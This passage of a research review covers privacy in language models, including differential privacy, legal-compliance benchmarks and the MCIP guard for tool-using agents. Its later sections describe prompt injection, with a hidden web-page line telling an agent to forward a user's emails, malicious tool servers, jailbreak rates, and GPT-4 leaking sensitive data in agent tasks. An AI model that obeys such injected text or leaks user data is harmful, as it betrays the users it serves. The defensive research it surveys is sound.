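VaultGemma is much less useful than current models. It answered 11% of the questions on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 and 6% for a GPT-2 model from 2019. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 39%, below Gemma 3 at 61% and GPT-2 at 48%. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues also found VaultGemma 9 to 11 points less accurate than Gemma 3 when writing about AI and science.

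### Federated learning, cryptography and unlearning

In its survey, the group is also cautious about the main alternatives to DP. In federated learning, several organizations train a model together by exchanging updates instead of raw data. But attackers can reconstruct text from the updates, and DP-SGD, the remedy researchers usually propose, causes the same loss of utility.

Cryptography is more relevant to the gap that PrivLM-Bench found, because it can protect what a user enters. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data, and secure multi-party computation splits the data among several computers so that none of them sees all of it. Both are slow for language models, especially for operations other than addition and multiplication. Some researchers replace those operations with simpler ones, which speeds up the computation but can make the model less accurate and require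 retraining. Others keep the model unchanged and design better protocols, which preserves accuracy but speeds up the computation only modestly. The group hopes that combining these two approaches will help, but thinks that making cryptography practical for language models still needs work.

The expanded survey adds a short discussion of unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In its most striking example, an unlearning defense cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one small model from 82.6% to 7.7%. That result concerns harmful answers in general, so it is weak evidence that unlearning can reliably erase a person's data.

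### Worst-case guarantees or measured attacks

The group criticizes many published attacks, much as it criticizes DP, for assuming an attacker with unrealistic access. It considers training data extraction the most practical attack, since the attacker only needs to send prompts and read the answers. Membership inference also requires candidate records and the model's confidence in them. Attacks on embeddings or updates, including the group's own early ones, need information that services don't normally show to users.

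In PrivLM-Bench, several models resisted the attacks even without DP. For instance, LiRA did no better than guessing on ordinary BERT models. Li and colleagues infer that current attacks are much weaker than those DP is designed to withstand. They call for stronger attacks, and for defenses that relax the worst-case requirement to match what attackers can do.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) give reasons to be wary of that inference in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They reexamined five defenses for image classifiers that offered no formal guarantee but had done well in tests. After adapting the attack to each defense and focusing on the most vulnerable records, they found about ten times as much leakage as the original evaluations had.

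Much of their argument concerns average measures of privacy. They imagine a "defense" that reveals whether one particular person's record is in the training data but nothing about anyone else. Across a dataset of 50,000 records, this would raise an attack's success rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defense would pass a standard test despite completely exposing that person.

The membership inference scores in PrivLM-Bench are averages of this kind. The results for BERT therefore don't show that every record was safe, and Li and colleagues list the attack's poor performance as a limitation. For GPT-2, they used a simpler version of LiRA with one comparison model, instead of the 128 they trained for BERT and RoBERTa. The planted secrets are closer to the test that Aerni and colleagues recommend, and they revealed much more leakage. In GPT-2 medium without DP, membership inference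 scored only 54%, but 91% of the secrets were exposed. The secrets were repeated many times, so they represent unusually vulnerable data, but a privacy test most needs to catch such cases.

Aerni and colleagues do support the group on one point, that the noise needed for a strong formal guarantee can be far more than is needed to stop known attacks. They tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, with so little noise that its guarantee was meaningless, and it still protected the most vulnerable records better than any of the five other defenses. Their experiments used small images, so the result may not carry over fully to language models.

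Relaxing the guarantee is riskier when attacks are improving quickly. A failed attack shows only that one method did not work, while a DP guarantee with a small $\varepsilon$ also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. For example, a defense with just enough noise to stop the group's embedding inversion attack might well have failed against vec2text a few months later.

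## Judging privacy by context, in law and in agents (2024 to 2026)

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training data, but it doesn't determine when a model should share information. By 2024, the group was arguing that this depends on who shares what with whom, and why. In their survey, Li and colleagues criticize the usual method in commercial products, which is to find and mask names, places and other PII in a user's text before it reaches the model.

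Such filters block too much. If a filter removes every location, the model can't help a user find a nearby restaurant. If a user invents a character with an address and phone number, masking those details spoils the story without protecting anyone. Filters also miss some privacy risks, because a model can infer personal traits from a whole conversation even if no single remark is private. Li and colleagues therefore call for systems that can reason about a whole situation.

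### Contextual integrity

The group took its framework from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (CI), which holds that privacy means information flows that fit the norms of their context. Five parameters describe a flow. When a family doctor refers a patient to a heart specialist, they are:

- the sender, who is the family doctor
- the recipient, who is the specialist
- the subject, who is the patient
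- the information type, such as test results
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on the flow, here that the specialist uses the results for treatment and keeps them confidential

This flow fits the norms of medicine, but the doctor would break those norms by sending the same results to the patient's employer without consent. A PII filter can't distinguish the two flows because the text is identical.

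Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, express the idea as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, a set of flows $F$ complies with its context if

$$\text{for every } f \in F \text{ there is a } p \in P \text{ with } p(f) = 1.$$

Here $f$ is one flow, with its subject, sender, recipient and information type, and $P$ is the set of transmission principles. Principle $p$ allows the flow when $p(f) = 1$, and the formula requires at least one such principle for each flow. Real laws also contain prohibitions and exceptions, and the formula doesn't specify what happens when one rule allows a flow and another forbids it.

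To apply the theory, researchers also need to know the norms. The group took them mainly from law, where the rules are written down and courts and regulators have already decided many cases. GoldCoin (2024) generated scenarios from privacy law to help models recognize violations. Privacy Checklist, first posted later that year, turned legal rules into a checklist that a model can consult when judging a case.

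### Testing models on legal cases

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, built a much larger test and published it at the ACL conference. They collected 6,351 cases and asked models whether a particular law permits each one, prohibits it or does not apply. The cases come from four areas:

- **GDPR**, the EU's data protection law: 2,462 real violations, plus 675 permitted examples drawn from companies' privacy policies and invented scenarios.
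- **EU AI Act**: 3,000 invented scenarios. The law was too new to have produced any cases, so the researchers took an online compliance checker, listed the possible sequences of answers and had GPT-4o write a scenario for each.
- **HIPAA**, the US health privacy law: just over 200 real court cases from GoldCoin.
- **Other US law**: 70 cases on privacy and technology from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

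The researchers also split the first three laws into individual rules and used GPT-4o to identify the CI parameters in each rule and case. Laws use general terms, while a case may name a particular company, so the team built networks linking specific terms to general ones, covering about 9,000 roles and 8,000 kinds of personal information. Three authors checked samples of this work and agreed with at least 90% of it.

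The table shows each model's accuracy, first when it answered directly and then when the researchers told it to plan and reason step by step.

| Model | GDPR | EU AI Act | HIPAA | ACLU cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72% → 68% | 50% → 44% | 46% → 61% | 45% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% → 89% | 50% → 65% | 69% → 72% | 51% → 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 78% → 86% | 66% → 67% |
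| GPT-4o-mini | 92% → 66% | 74% → 67% | 81% → 68% | 70% → 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 80% → 90% | 78% → 75% | 70% → 88% | 55% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% → 48% | 73% → 61% | 89% → 82% | 65% → 59% |

The GDPR scores overstate how well the models judge violations. About 78% of the cases are violations, so a model that always answered "prohibited" would beat Mistral's 72%. The permitted and prohibited examples also come largely from different kinds of documents, so a model may score well partly by telling privacy policies from enforcement cases.

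Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did worse with it in all four areas. Part of the drop may come from formatting, since the researchers counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't read it.

Retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant rules and adds them to the prompt, was no more reliable. The researchers tried it on the three smallest models, which all improved on HIPAA but got worse on GDPR, where Mistral fell from 72% to 43%. Accuracy rose consistently when the researchers supplied the correct CI parameters and the applicable rules themselves, so the main problem seems to be finding the right rule. The lookup relied on matching words, and descriptions of everyday events seldom use a law's vocabulary.

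Models were better at identifying the CI parameters. On multiple-choice questions about who sent what to whom, they averaged around 90% when the wrong options were clearly different from the right one. The averages fell to 55–67% when the options were close in meaning, and such fine distinctions can decide legal cases.

### Training models to judge, and dealing with missing facts

Hu and colleagues tried to improve these judgments by training OpenThinker-7B, a small model already trained to reason about science and mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning on about 5,000 cases from PrivaCI-Bench, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on the examples that passed their checks. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one.

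In the version published at the EMNLP conference, Hu and colleagues report that the two training stages together raised average accuracy on the three laws by 8.58 percentage points, from 79.71% to 88.29%. Fine-tuning brought accuracy to 87.36%, and reinforcement learning added less than one point. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower, at 86.52%.

Even that gain rests on very few cases. Accuracy on the AI Act did not change, and the HIPAA scores are consistent with a test set of only 43 cases, in which one more correct answer accounts for the whole gain. Reinforcement learning did more for the model's grasp of context, raising its score on questions about the CI parameters from 71.75% to 75.33%. It also improved another model's accuracy on the AI Act by about 20 points when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning stage. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning for legal verdicts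 therefore seems to overlap with what fine-tuning already provides.

Short descriptions of cases often leave out facts that could change the verdict. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who accepts ChatGPT's terms of use. Most models would treat this as valid consent, but if the person is a child under 13 in the EU, a guardian has to authorize it.

For the GDPR, ContextLens has the model go through the law's articles and answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each, rather than give an overall verdict. A fixed program then combines the answers. It first checks whether the law applies, then special conditions such as those for children or health data, then ordinary provisions and finally general principles. If two levels conflict, the higher one prevails, which fills the gap in the earlier formula. The program lists every "not sure" as a missing fact.

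With this method, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on the GDPR and the AI Act rose from 82% to 90% without training, surpassing Context Reasoner's. Nearly all the improvement came from the AI Act, where accuracy rose from 71% to 88%. On the GDPR, GPT-4o-mini stayed at 92%, and all four reasoning models got worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, fell from 92% to 83%.

The AI Act result is partly circular. The compliance checker produced the benchmark's scenarios and correct answers, and ContextLens asks the model the checker's questions and follows the same paths to a verdict. It could not reconstruct the procedure behind the correct answer this way in a real dispute. The GDPR results, which include real cases, are probably a better guide.

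The models reported missing facts in 98–100% of the cases, usually about five or more per case. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing test cases are incomplete. That is plausible but not very informative, because the GDPR version covers 32 points and a short description can hardly settle them all. A user would mainly want to know which missing fact could reverse the verdict.

ContextLens also gives a firm verdict when important facts are missing. In one case, Microsoft had told its users about changes to its privacy policy. Gemini could not determine whether a contract made the data processing lawful and found no other legal basis, so the program returned "prohibited", while the benchmark's answer was "permitted". Li and colleagues think the program may have been right, which casts some doubt on the benchmark's labels.

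### Tracking what agents do with data

In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (October 2025), two other researchers, Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li, argue that the field has focused too much on memorized training data. They call for more work on leaks during use, the inference of personal traits and the risks of agents.

An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools such as search, email or databases. New Bing was an early example of a model connected to a tool. Since 2024, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) has given developers a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. In MCP, a user's request goes to a client program, which can call tools on servers that other people run. Each call may carry personal data, and a malicious server can send back instructions as well as results.

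Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCIP*, argue that MCP lacks a way to track these exchanges and a model to check them for danger. Their proposal records each step as a flow with the five CI parameters. If a user asks for their body mass index, the log contains four flows:

1. The user sends their weight and height to the assistant, with consent as the principle.
2. The assistant sends the same data to a calculator tool because the calculation requires it.
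3. The tool returns the result to the assistant as part of its service.
4. The assistant gives the user the result they requested.

A guard model checks the log for signs of trouble. A single flow may have the wrong recipient, for example when a malicious tool copies the name of a legitimate one to collect users' queries. The log may contain an unnecessary step, such as an extra tool call that a server inserted, or lack a necessary one, such as an identity check. The steps may also be in the wrong order, for example when the agent opens the data before checking the user's identity.

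To test models, the researchers altered 200 conversations from a public dataset of tool use to create examples of ten risk types, including fake data, false identities and repeated calls to the same tool. The benchmark has 2,218 examples, including safe ones. For training, they used DeepSeek-R1 to convert other conversations from the same dataset into flow logs, producing 13,830 examples. They then used these to fine-tune xLAM-2-8b, a Salesforce model built for calling tools.

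The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a conversation was safe and how often it identified the exact risk. The researchers repeated the second test with tools from another dataset. The last column gives accuracy on a standard test of ordinary tool use.

| Model | Safe or unsafe | Exact risk | Exact risk, unfamiliar tools | Ordinary tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b before training | 57% | 13% | 14% | 72% |
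| MCIP guard model | 76% | 54% | 42% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 42% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 41% | 47% | 61% |

Training helped a great deal but lowered performance in ordinary tool use by about six points. Jing and colleagues found that models built for tool use tend to approve almost any call. They suggest that these models learn how to call a tool but not whether they should. However, the guard did worse than both large general models on unfamiliar tools. It may have partly learned the patterns of one dataset, which matters because new MCP tools can appear at any time.

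The guard still missed the exact risk in nearly half of the main test, and all the logs were synthetic because the researchers could not collect real ones. They also did not test the guard against attackers who adapt to it. The logs may be a weak point because the transmission principle can come from a tool's own description, which the operator of a malicious server can write to make a harmful flow look necessary.

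Several of MCIP's risks resemble prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input to divert it from the user's request. For example, a hidden line in a web page could tell an agent to forward the user's emails. Li and colleagues' survey lists common defenses, such as reminding the model of its original task or marking where outside data begins and ends. In *Robustness via Referencing* (2025), Yulin Chen, Haoran Li, Yangqiu Song and others found that it is hard to suppress a model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. They instead have the model state which instruction each part of its answer follows, and a filter then removes any part that doesn't answer the user's own instruction. This reduced the success rate of attacks to zero in some tests. Because undoing an action is harder than filtering an answer, an agent would need such a check before it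 sends an email or changes a file.

### Beyond legal verdicts

Law supplies only some of the norms that contextual integrity depends on. Someone who shares a friend's secret with another friend usually hasn't broken the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities, but has still violated the first friend's privacy. In their survey, Li and colleagues write that people's views of privacy also depend on social norms, ethnicity and religion, and that researchers have barely explored these differences. The later benchmarks don't address them. *Context Reasoner* and *ContextLens* also set aside conflicts between laws, although a company may have to follow several at once.

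Song presents the work mainly as a matter of compliance. A talk at WeBank in December 2024 was titled "AI Privacy & Safety Compliance: From Checklist to Reasoning". In 2025, Song spoke on "Towards Compliant LLM Agents" at Huawei, whose researchers co-authored PrivaCI-Bench, Context Reasoner and MCIP. A 2026 workshop talk was titled "Trustworthy AI through the Lens of Compliance". Song's current research topics include compliance with company rules and social norms as well as laws, but the group's main tests so far concern laws.

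PrivaCI-Bench gives the model a description of a case and a question about it, but an agent writing an email has to recognize without prompting that a privacy question has come up. In PrivacyLens (2024), Yijia Shao and colleagues tested how models handle private information when they carry out tasks. Models were better at answering questions about privacy norms than at following those norms in these tasks. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

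Training models to decide what to disclose may narrow this gap. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to reason about what to share while completing a task. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the same experiments, which used only about 700 synthetic examples. The models inappropriately disclosed much less information without doing worse at their tasks, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which covers actions and tool calls.

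Context Reasoner also used reinforcement learning, but it rewarded correct legal verdicts. Hu and colleagues tested the resulting model on law, general knowledge and truthfulness, but not on what it disclosed when carrying out a task. It is therefore unclear whether a model trained to judge privacy cases would disclose less when it writes an email on someone's behalf.
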